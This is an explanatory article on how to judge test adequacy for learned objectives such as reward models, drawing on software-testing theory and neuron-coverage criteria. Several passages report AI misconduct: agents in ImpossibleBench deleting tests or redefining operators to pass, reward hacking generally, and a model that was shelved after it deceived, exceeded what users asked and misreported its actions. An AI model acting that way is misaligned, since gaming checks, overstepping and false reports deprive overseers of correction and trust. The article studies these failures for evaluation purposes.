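# What counts as adequate test coverage for a learned objective

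## Learned objectives and the vocabulary of testing

A learned objective is a goal that a machine picks up in training rather than one a programmer writes down. Software engineers have argued for half a century about when a program has been tested enough, and they have built measures to help decide, such as the share of the program's code that the tests run. Developers of AI systems face a similar question about objectives. They train a system on examples of better and worse behaviour, test it on further examples, and then have to decide whether good results on those examples justify relying on it elsewhere.

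Learned objectives can be explicit or implicit. An explicit objective is a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a numerical score for how good the reply is. An implicit objective is the set of values that a trained system acts on. A tester can give a reward model any text and read the score, but has to infer a trained system's values from what the system does.

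### Fitting a reward model, and using it

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Annotators compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the network until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

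The bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and puts the chance that a judge picks item i over item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is an exponential, p = eʳ, the formula turns into one about differences between scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

- x is the prompt.
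- y₁ and y₂ are two replies to it.
- P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂.
- r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to reply y.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

For each comparison in the data, the training loss is −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where y_c is the chosen reply and y_r the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Training finds the network weights that minimize the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

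Only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives an example with three replies about Schrödinger's cat. A correct reply scored 4.48. The same reply with one word wrong ("entanglement" instead of "superposition") scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong reply scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct reply has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong reply and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one.

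Once developers have a reward model they can use it in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n sampling: a language model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model's own weights stay as they were. The other use is to train a policy, the rule by which a system picks actions or outputs in each situation. Here the language model is the policy, and training adjusts its weights so as to maximise

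average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimized for it without restraint ends up with high scores and poor replies.

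Reward models are no longer the only source of reward. Mathematics and programming tasks often allow an automatic check against a known answer. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Although a check against an answer key is not learned, a policy trained against it still acquires values of some kind.

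### Values that have to be inferred

The values a system learns need not match whatever produced the reward. One way to learn about them is to ask the system, but *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the preferences a language model states can differ from those its choices reveal, and that the gap depends on how the researcher elicits them.

Another way to identify a learned objective is to infer it from behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies, one from a language model trained to be less toxic and one from the model before that training. They assumed that a hidden reward, a weighted sum of features of the text, explained the difference, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the weights. They computed a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single best estimate. A wide distribution means that many different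 rewards fit the behaviour about equally well, and further batches of replies should narrow it. The researchers could check their answer because they had trained the less toxic model themselves and knew the reward they had used, but the values of a system in ordinary use can't be checked this way.

That distribution is wide partly because collecting more data under the training conditions cannot always distinguish one reward function from another. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two reward functions can produce identical outputs throughout training and still encourage very different behaviour once conditions change.

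### Terms from software testing

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, supplies much of the vocabulary. A test case is an input on which testers run the program, and a test set is a collection of test cases. The specification is the statement, written or implied, of what the program should do. A fault is a defect in the program, such as a plus sign where a minus belongs. A failure is a run in which the program produces a wrong output. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no input triggers it.

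A test requires both an input and a judgment of whether the output is correct, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) says of software written by AI agents. The source of that judgment is called the oracle, and it can be a person, a rule, another program or another model. Often no reliable oracle is available, which testers call the oracle problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes this problem as a central challenge for machine-learning components.

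In machine learning, a case is in-distribution if it is like the cases from which developers drew their training and test data, and out-of-distribution if it is unlike them. Developers usually set aside part of the data for testing, so the test cases are new to the system but still in-distribution.

The terms carry over from an ordinary program to a learned objective roughly as follows.

| Term | Sorting program | Reward model | Trained policy |
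|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | A list of numbers | A prompt with two replies | A request or situation |
| Specification | Ascending order, no number lost | The better reply scores higher | The intended conduct, only partly in writing |
| Oracle | A few lines of code | An annotator's label or an answer key | A person or model judging the conduct |
| Fault | A wrong comparison in the code | A bonus for something irrelevant, such as length | A value the developers did not intend |
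| Failure | An unsorted list | A higher score for the worse reply | An act contrary to the specification |

The usual measure for a reward model is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score. A high accuracy raises an old question from software testing about how much a good test result proves. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Software engineers responded with adequacy criteria, rules for judging whether, or to what degree, a test set is enough for a given program and specification.

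### Where learned objectives differ from ordinary programs

Someone testing a sorting program can read its code, find a branch that no test has reached and write a test that reaches it. A reward model has no such branches, only billions of numerical weights, and these contain no readable rule such as "add points for length". *CDRRM* (2026) counts this opacity among the weaknesses of reward models that return only a score, and describes a move towards models that write a critique, or a set of criteria, before they judge. A tester can read the critique, but the verdict may not depend on it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which concerns the testing of AI in safety-critical settings, identifies two further difficulties, the size of the input domain and the lack of a reliable rule for when to stop testing.

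The specification is a harder problem still. Sorting can be fully specified as "ascending order, no number lost". AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested such documents by giving twelve leading language models more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forced a choice between values. It found principles that contradicted each other, passages open to several readings and passages too coarse to distinguish a better response from a worse one. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. *Mind the Gap* explains that when principles conflict or don't cover a case, the choice is left to annotators and training algorithms. In those cases, a tester has no agreed statement of right behaviour to test against.

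Training a policy against a reward model shifts the policy towards whatever scores highly, including replies whose scores are too high by mistake. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a fault that random inputs would rarely expose. This is called reward hacking, when the proxy goes up and the true objective does not. A sorting program, by contrast, does nothing to bring about the inputs on which it fails. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reports a demonstration with AI agents that write code, where the proxy is a suite of tests. The ImpossibleBench benchmark used tests that contradicted the task's specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted the tests, and others redefined the operators that the tests relied on.

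### A worked example

A small invented example illustrates these points numerically. A reply is either correct (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and either long (l = 1) or not (l = 0). The true reward, which is what the developers want, is c. The learned reward is 0.4c + 0.6l.

| Reply | c | l | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Incorrect, long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
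| Correct, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Incorrect, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test data contain two types of pair. Type A pairs have a correct long reply and an incorrect short one. The learned reward gives the correct reply 1.0 and the incorrect one 0, so it ranks every type A pair correctly. Type B pairs have a correct short reply and an incorrect long one. The learned reward gives the correct reply 0.4 and the incorrect one 0.6, so it ranks every type B pair wrongly. If 95% of the test pairs are type A and 5% are type B, the learned reward is 95% accurate.

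The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are stipulated, but training could fail to rule them out. On a type A pair, the true reward and the learned reward both show a difference of exactly 1, so they have the same Bradley–Terry loss. Training data made up only of type A pairs therefore could not favour one over the other. Even if 5% of the pairs are type B, the average loss is about 0.338 for the learned reward and 0.313 for the true one, a gap that only weakly favours the true reward.

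Real preference data show the same bias, but less strongly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a range of 56 to 63% for how often the longer reply is chosen in open datasets, and notes that reward models trained on such data amplify the bias. RM-Bench contains pairs similar to both types. It starts from detailed, formatted replies, some correct and some incorrect. A language model rewrote each reply in two plainer styles, and every correct version was then paired with every incorrect one. The reward model with the best overall result in 2024 scored 89.0% when the correct reply had the richer style, but 46.6%, which is below chance, when the incorrect reply did.

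Wang and colleagues also show that an average can hide large differences between reward models. Their unmodified model scored 87.6% on the first kind of pair and 42.4% on the second. After they reweighted the training data to counter the bias, the scores were 73.6% and 56.6%. Overall accuracy, which also includes pairs of matched style, fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%.

Whether the flaw in the example does harm depends on how the developers use the learned reward. Best-of-n sampling always selects a correct reply if the candidates include a correct long one, because nothing else scores 1.0, but it always selects an incorrect reply if the only candidates are correct short replies and incorrect long ones. The flaw is more likely to cause harm in policy training, because a policy that cannot work out the answer still gets 0.6 for a long reply, which is more than it would get for a correct short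 one.

With actual reward models, too, how much a test result predicts depends on how the model is used. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with how well each picked the best of 16 replies, and found a correlation of 0.87. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the scores were much less predictive. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and some of the top scorers did badly because they were trained from a different base model than the policy. Likewise, the 95% in the worked example is true of the pairs in the test set, but the developers still need to establish what use the test is meant to support and what would make the test set adequate for it.

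## What makes a test set adequate

Whether a hundred pairs of replies are enough to test a reward model depends on the reward model, on what its developers want from it and on which pairs they choose. Zhu and colleagues combine these in one function. An adequacy criterion C takes a program p, a specification s and a test set t, and in its simplest form it returns a yes or a no:

C(p, s, t) ∈ {true, false}

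In this form, C is a stopping rule: testers may stop adding cases once it returns true. In its other form, C returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. Testers can turn this degree into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold r and calling t adequate whenever C(p, s, t) ≥ r.

For a learned objective, p is the trained network with all its weights, s is the intended behaviour and t is a collection of prompts or situations. Suppose a company's specification lists 40 principles, and its test set has at least one case for 30 of them. The degree of adequacy is 0.75, and if the threshold is 0.9, testing has to continue. Zhu and colleagues say explicitly that testers have to check the outputs, but that the measure of adequacy does not depend on what they find.

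Criteria differ in where their list of items comes from. A specification-based criterion takes it from the statement of what the system should do, as with the 40 principles. A program-based criterion takes it from the program itself, such as its branches, or its neurons if it is a network. An interface-based criterion uses only knowledge about the inputs, as does random sampling from the requests users are likely to send. An outside tester with only a chat window can check how many principles a set of prompts covers, but program-based criteria usually require a record of what happened inside the system during each test.

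### Tests that would prove correctness

Dijkstra's remark that testing never shows the absence of bugs did not settle the matter. Three years later Goodenough and Gerhart proved, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), that properly structured tests can show exactly that. Their theorem depends on two properties of a criterion:

- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it lead to the same result, so that the program either passes every one of them or fails every one.
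- A criterion is valid if an incorrect program always fails at least one of the test sets that satisfy it.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and a program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program were incorrect, it would fail some other satisfying test set, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail the first one too, because the criterion is reliable. Since it passed the first one, the program is correct.

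The length-biased reward model in the worked example shows how a criterion can have one property without the other. Say the model passes a test set if it ranks every pair correctly. One criterion accepts any 100 type A pairs, in which the correct reply is long and the incorrect one is short. It is reliable, because the model passes every such set, but it isn't valid, because none of these sets exposes the bias. Another criterion accepts any 100 pairs of either type. It is valid but unreliable, because the result depends on whether the set includes a type B pair, in which the correct reply is short and the incorrect one is long. Requiring at least one type B pair gives both properties. But only someone who already suspected the length bias would think of requiring it, and the requirement might not help with a model that has some other bias.

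Goodenough and Gerhart knew that the practical value of their theorem depended on showing when a test is reliable, and they gave examples in which running every statement or every path of a program was not enough. Zhu and colleagues describe two results that ended the search for an ideal criterion. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for every program. Intuitively, a procedure that produced such test sets could also decide whether any given program is correct, which no general procedure can do. In 1980 Weyuker and Ostrand showed that the two properties are not independent, because every criterion is reliable or valid, or both, for any given program. If a criterion is not valid for a program, the program is incorrect but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion. The criterion is then reliable because its test sets all give the same result,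 even though none of them exposes a fault.

Howden's result does not strictly apply to a reward model, which accepts texts only up to some maximum length and so has finitely many inputs. A criterion that requires testing all of them is both reliable and valid, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and texts of 1,000 fragments, that would mean 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Validity also assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which is not true where the principles in a specification conflict.

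### Weyuker's axioms

Researchers then turned to criteria that were merely workable, and proposed a great many of them. Elaine Weyuker, in a 1984 report that became a paper in 1986, asked what properties any reasonable criterion ought to have. She proposed eight axioms:

- Applicability: every program has an adequate test set.
- Non-exhaustive applicability: for at least one program, some test set that leaves out possible inputs is adequate.
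- Monotonicity: adding cases to an adequate test set leaves it adequate.
- Inadequate empty set: the empty test set is adequate for no program.
- Antiextensionality: two programs can give the same output on every input, and still a test set is adequate for one and not for the other.
- General multiple change: two programs can have the same structure and differ only in details such as constants, and still need different tests.
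- Antidecomposition: a test set can be adequate for a whole program although the values it sends to one component are inadequate for that component.
- Anticomposition: tests can be adequate for each of two components that run in sequence and inadequate for the combination.

Frankl and Weyuker (1988) pointed out in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* that most criteria based on paths through the code, including popular ones, fail applicability because some programs contain paths that no input can trigger. Testers can safely remove these paths from the list, since they cannot run in use either. A criterion for a trained policy can fail for a different reason. Its list may include a situation that no developer could responsibly stage, such as "the system controls a power grid and nobody is watching", and a simulation is a different input. Testers cannot safely remove this situation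 from the list, because it may still arise in use.

Non-exhaustive applicability is a very weak axiom, since one program is enough to satisfy it. A reward model may have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a useful criterion has to be satisfiable by a tiny fraction of them, and the axiom doesn't specify which. The axiom about the empty set matters more than it seems to, because a developer who argues that the objective must be right because the training data were good is proposing to do without tests.

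Monotonicity rules out accuracy, which developers use constantly, as a measure of adequacy. The learned reward in the worked example scores 95% on a test set of 95 type A pairs and 5 type B pairs. Adding 100 more type B pairs lowers its accuracy to 47.5%. If "adequate" meant "at least 90% accurate on the test set", the smaller test set would be adequate and the larger one inadequate, although the larger one contains the smaller and is plainly the better test. Accuracy measures how well the model did, so it can't also measure how thoroughly somebody tested it.

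Antiextensionality is easiest to accept for a program-based criterion. Suppose two programs check whether a number is even by dividing by two, but the second handles 1,000,000 in a separate branch. They give identical answers, but only the second needs a test with 1,000,000 if the aim is to run every branch. Networks can differ in the same way. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged. Doubling all the weights leading into it and halving all those leading out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But a test that drove the neuron to 0.8 before the change now drives it to 1.6. If a criterion counts a neuron as covered once it passes 1.0, that test covers the neuron only after the change.

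A benchmark with a fixed list of topics applies the same standard to every network, so it violates antiextensionality. This would be harmless if testers knew that two networks gave identical outputs everywhere, since the networks would then behave identically in use. But testers know at most that the networks agreed on the tests, as the true reward and the learned reward do on every type A pair.

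Weyuker's axiom of general multiple change applies directly to model updates. A model and its fine-tuned successor typically run the same code and differ only in their constants, the weights, which is unusual for two programs in ordinary software. The axiom implies that a test set that was adequate for the old weights may be inadequate for the new ones, even if the architecture is unchanged.

### A reward model inside a training loop

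The antidecomposition and anticomposition axioms concern programs built from components, and a reward model is often a component of a larger system. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepted both axioms but found them of little practical use. They treat a component as a section of a program that runs before or after another section, which is not how modular software works, and they describe only the worst case. He instead defined a component's relevant inputs as those that the larger program actually sends it. A test set is adequate for the component's use in that program if it covers every class of relevant input. Rosenblum proved that a test set can be adequate for a component on its own but inadequate for the program that uses it, and vice versa.

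The same problem arises with the four replies in the worked example. Suppose the criterion requires at least one long reply and at least one short one. A test set with the correct long reply and the incorrect short one satisfies it. Now suppose developers use the reward model to train a policy on problems that are too hard for the policy, so all its replies are incorrect. The reward model then receives no long replies except incorrect ones, which it overrates. The test set contains no long incorrect replies, so it is inadequate for the training loop even though it is adequate for the reward model.

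If a team uses a reward model only to judge computer code, tests on code may be adequate. They stop being adequate if another team adopts the model to judge medical advice.

Rosenblum's model does not account for relevant inputs that change during training. An ordinary program's relevant inputs stay the same as long as its code does, but a reward model's are the policy's replies, which change as the policy does. Nobody can list these replies beforehand, so testers would have to keep sampling them as the policy trains and retest the reward model on them. This may be one reason why scores on RewardBench 2 predicted so little about trained policies.

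Testing only the finished system does not solve the problem either. A training run can produce a well-behaved policy while using only a small part of the reward model's range, and the next run, on different prompts, may use the rest.

### Objections to the axioms

Weyuker had used the axioms to assess well-known testing strategies. Zweben and Gourlay (1989) soon criticized the approach in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, which appeared in the journal that had published the axioms. According to Zhu and colleagues, the complaint, which Hamlet also made that year, was that most criteria come out alike under the axioms, so the axioms are little help in choosing among them. This is partly because five of the eight axioms assert only that some program exists for which a certain thing can happen, so a single odd program is enough to satisfy each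 of them.

Weyuker, whose reply appeared with the comments, had already tried to strengthen the system in 1988 by adding three axioms. Renaming a program's variables should not affect adequacy; for every number n, some program should need exactly n test cases; and an adequate test set should run every reachable statement. The first axiom makes sense for networks, since reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections is a kind of renaming. The third achieves little for networks, because almost any input runs nearly all of their code.

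The critics are right that the axioms cannot pick out a good criterion, but the axioms are still useful for identifying bad ones, such as the accuracy threshold above.

Zhu and Hall tried a different approach in 1993 and wrote axioms for degrees of adequacy. The empty test set gets 0, the exhaustive one gets 1, and adding cases never lowers the degree. They also included a law of diminishing returns: the more somebody has tested a program, the less a given set of further tests can add. If c is a subset of d, then for any test set t

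C(t ∪ c) − C(c) ≥ C(t ∪ d) − C(d)

where p and s stay the same throughout. This fits the worked example, in which another thousand type A pairs would add almost nothing to the first 95. It does not fit tests that work by comparison. Suppose a tester asks a model the same medical question twice, once as a doctor and once as a patient, to see whether the advice changes. One answer alone shows nothing about that, so the second question adds more after the first than it would have added without it. Testers can rescue the law by counting the two questions as a single test case, as reward-model benchmarks do with pairs of replies.

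Zhu and Hall's theory also implies that most criteria have no conversion between them like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A degree of 0.9 for covering principles is therefore not comparable with a degree of 0.9 for covering neurons, and the average of the two is meaningless.

### Three claims behind one word

People who call a test set adequate may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

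The most modest claim is that testing may stop. This is a decision about effort. Zhu and colleagues note that testing usually stops when the money or the time runs out, and a criterion improves on that practice. A company that has covered 36 of its 40 principles can truthfully say it has reached a threshold of 0.9, but this doesn't show that 0.9 is a good threshold. Rosenblum cites experiments on ordinary code in which test sets needed coverage of about 90% or more to be really effective at finding faults, but there is no reason to expect the same figure to hold for a list of principles.

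A stronger claim is that the tests would have exposed any fault of a listed kind. To support it, testers need the list and evidence that their tests detect the faults on it. They can get this evidence by planting such faults and measuring the fraction the tests catch, which is called the mutation score. In the worked example, five type B pairs are enough to expose the bonus for length, but they might miss a bonus for flattery. The claim does not extend to unlisted faults.

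The strongest claim is that the test results assure future conduct. No criterion supports this on its own, because the claim covers cases outside the test set, and connecting those to the cases inside it takes further assumptions. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) call these assumptions hypotheses and complain that testers usually leave them implicit. They explain that the stronger the hypotheses are, the smaller the test set can be. A tester who assumes next to nothing has to test every input, while one who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests. Practical testing lies between these extremes.

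A reward model that ranks one pair of replies to a question correctly can still misrank another pair. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct reply beat a short wrong reply but lost to a longer wrong one. Testing only one pair per question therefore relies on a false assumption, that a model which ranks one pair correctly will rank them all correctly. If the tester doesn't write this assumption down, it will probably go unchecked, even though one extra pair would have been enough to check it here.

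The relationship between the modest claims and the strong one is an open problem even for ordinary software. Zhu and colleagues concede that it remains unclear exactly how a criterion relates to the reliability of software that passes it, though they mention attempts to define adequacy through theories of inductive inference.

### Adequacy and acceptance

All three claims are about the tests. Whether the system passed them is a separate question, called acceptance, and should not be part of the definition of adequacy. Counting a test set as adequate only if the program gets every case in it right has an absurd consequence. Weyuker proved that if a criterion includes this condition and is also monotonic, only correct programs can satisfy it.

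To prove this, let t be adequate for p, and let d be any input. By monotonicity, t with d added is also adequate for p. By the condition on results, p is right on every case in the enlarged set, including d. Since d could be any input, p is right on all inputs.

Applicability, which says that every program has an adequate test set, would then imply that every program is correct. Weyuker found that the original definition of mutation adequacy required the program to be correct on the test set, and she recommended removing that requirement. Parrish and Zweben later tried to keep it by restricting monotonicity to test sets on which the program is correct. Weyuker's solution suits learned objectives better, because hardly any reward model is right on every input, so almost none could have an adequate test set with the requirement in place.

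Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, distinguish whether a program is correct, which is usually unknown, from whether the oracle passes it on a given test and whether the test set is adequate. They add that adequacy can depend on which oracle is used. In one of their examples, a short program should store a number and output it on the next step, but it doubles the number by mistake. Running every possible one-step test cannot expose the fault if the oracle checks only the output, but is certain to expose it if the oracle also checks the stored value. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, likewise treats selecting the tests and deciding whether the program has passed as separate steps, and bases each on hypotheses about the software.

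On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala,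 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

OpenAI did not need an adequate test set to reach this decision, because a few tests that cover a small part of a system's possible behavior can justify rejecting it, provided that the oracle judged them correctly. The oracle matters a great deal in the evaluation on reporting, since someone who reads only the model's report, and not a record of what it did, cannot tell an honest report from a false one. The mix of tests also matters when the standard is a rate. Whether a model shows "high levels of deception" depends on how many of the test situations gave it a reason to deceive, so a different mix could have changed whether the same model passed.

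Approval requires much more, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is an example. The review *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* welcomes several of the safety improvements that OpenAI reported for the model. But it flatly rejects inferring general statements about alignment from numerical results on everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The reviewer can accept every test result and still object, because the objection is that the tests are inadequate to support the strongest of the three claims.

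Developers who repair a rejected model face both questions again. If they retrain it until it passes the evaluations it failed, the new weights make it a new p, and by the axiom of general multiple change the old test set may not be adequate for it. If they retrained it on cases from those evaluations, it may pass only because it has learned those cases, and the developers need new ones to find out whether its behavior has changed elsewhere.

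## Coverage of a network's parts and of its inputs

The oldest adequacy criteria measure how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of branches they take, where each "if" has one branch for yes and one for no. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that they follow. Each "if" in a row doubles the number of paths, so ten make 1,024 paths and thirty make more than a billion.

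A small shop program gives members 10% off and then makes shipping free if the price is above 50. One test, a member spending 100, runs every statement but takes only two of the four branches and one of the four paths. A non-member spending 20 takes the other two branches, and a member spending 20 and a non-member spending 100 complete the paths. If the shop wanted free shipping to depend on the price before the discount, the program is wrong for members who spend between 50 and about 55.56, and none of the four tests falls in that range. A test has to run a faulty line to expose the fault, but running it may not be enough.

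Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage predicts how many faults a test set finds. They drew 31,000 random subsets from the developers' tests for five large Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, and measured the share of planted faults that each subset detected. Subsets with higher coverage generally detected more, with rank correlations often above 0.8. But larger subsets tend both to cover more and to detect more. Among subsets of equal size, the correlations were mostly low to moderate. In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost nothing. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage did.

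Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that holding test set size fixed gives the wrong comparison. Developers write tests to reach some goal, such as one test per function, and the goal determines the size of the test set. Small test sets with high coverage hardly occur in practice, so an experiment that isolates coverage from size creates a situation developers rarely face. Gopinath had earlier compared 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of planted faults, and that size added nothing to the correlation.

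Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also found more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among test sets from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. One reason is that a model may take the bug for intended behaviour. One model, shown a method that wrongly treated two equal texts as different, wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Testing a learned objective is closer to working from the buggy code, because no corrected version exists.

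Coverage is also of little use when nearly every test set reaches the maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100% in almost all cases, while the share of planted faults detected varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. In a neural network, statement coverage is near its maximum after the first test, so researchers looked for something else to count.

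### From statements to neurons

They chose neurons. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines the numbers it receives and outputs a single number, its activation. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage along with a testing tool called DeepXplore. The tester picks a threshold t and counts the neurons that at least one test drives above it:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose highest activation on the test set exceeds t) / (number of neurons)

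An invented network with four neurons shows how this works. The second column gives each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data.

| Neuron | Range in training | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 to 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 to 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the two tests cover A, B and D, so neuron coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.25 it is 100%, and with 0.75 it is 50%.

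Later criteria also use the training range. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal bands and counts the bands that the tests reach. With two bands per neuron, the tests reach both bands of A and B but only the lower band of C and D, so coverage is six bands out of eight, or 75%. Neuron D's activation of 1.3 is outside the training range, so it falls in no band. Neuron boundary coverage counts activations beyond either end of the range. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the maximum, and here it is one neuron in four.

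Surprise adequacy measures the distance between the pattern of activations that an input produces across many neurons and the patterns that the training data produced. This distance has no upper limit. To turn it into a coverage measure, testers set a lower and an upper bound, divide the interval between them into buckets, and count the buckets that contain at least one test.

### Why crossing a threshold is not taking a branch

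Neuron coverage is appealing because it resembles branch coverage, but the resemblance is superficial. A programmer writes an "if" statement because two kinds of case need different treatment, and the program does different things in each. No such change occurs in a network when an activation moves from 0.49 to 0.51. The tester chose 0.5 as the threshold for counting a neuron as covered, and a different choice can change the result greatly. When Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through Llama-2, an open language model, in *Antidote or Placebo?*, neuron coverage was 97% with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75.

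If the tests never take a branch, they cannot have exposed a fault in its code. But a neuron that stays below the coverage threshold has still contributed to every output, so the tests may already have exposed a fault in its weights.

A threshold of zero is a partial exception, because some neurons output zero for negative input and switch on when their input rises above zero. But the same kind of test data covered 100% of the neurons in BERT, an older language model, even at a threshold of 0.25, so it would also have covered all of them at zero.

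The most serious difference is that the fault can be in the weights that combine the neurons, and full neuron coverage can miss it. Take the learned reward from the worked example, 0.4c + 0.6l, and treat c (correct) and l (long) as two neurons. Suppose the test set is a single type A pair, a correct long reply and an incorrect short one. Both neurons are on for the first reply and off for the second, so neuron coverage is 100%, as is coverage with two bands per neuron. But the bonus for length shows only when one neuron is on and the other is off, and the test set has no correct short reply or incorrect long one, so the test misses it.

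### Coverage without thresholds

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called NLC, short for neural coverage, that dispenses with thresholds and takes account of how neurons vary together. For each layer of the network, it computes the covariance of every pair of neurons over the test set. Covariance is positive if two activations tend to rise and fall together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and near zero if they show no such tendency. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons,

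NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) × (sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j)

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, concluded that this criterion fails basic requirements. Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score, which violates Weyuker's axiom of monotonicity. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival approach, but readers can check the objection by hand. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

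The same thing happens in the worked example. For the type A pair, both variances and the covariance are 0.25, so NLC is 0.25. If the tester adds the two replies that expose the fault, the correct short one and the incorrect long one, the two neurons no longer vary together. The covariance drops to zero and NLC falls by half, to 0.125.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the score can fall, and proposed ignoring any test that lowers it. In the worked example, this would discard the replies that matter. The rule also makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two tests are ignored and the score is 100, but if +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test data 20 times for each of six image classifiers, a classifier's lowest score was up to 10.42% below its highest.

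NLC has no maximum, so it also can't be used to decide when to stop testing. The last layer accounted for over 89% of the total in every network the reviewers examined, although the designers meant NLC to reflect all layers.

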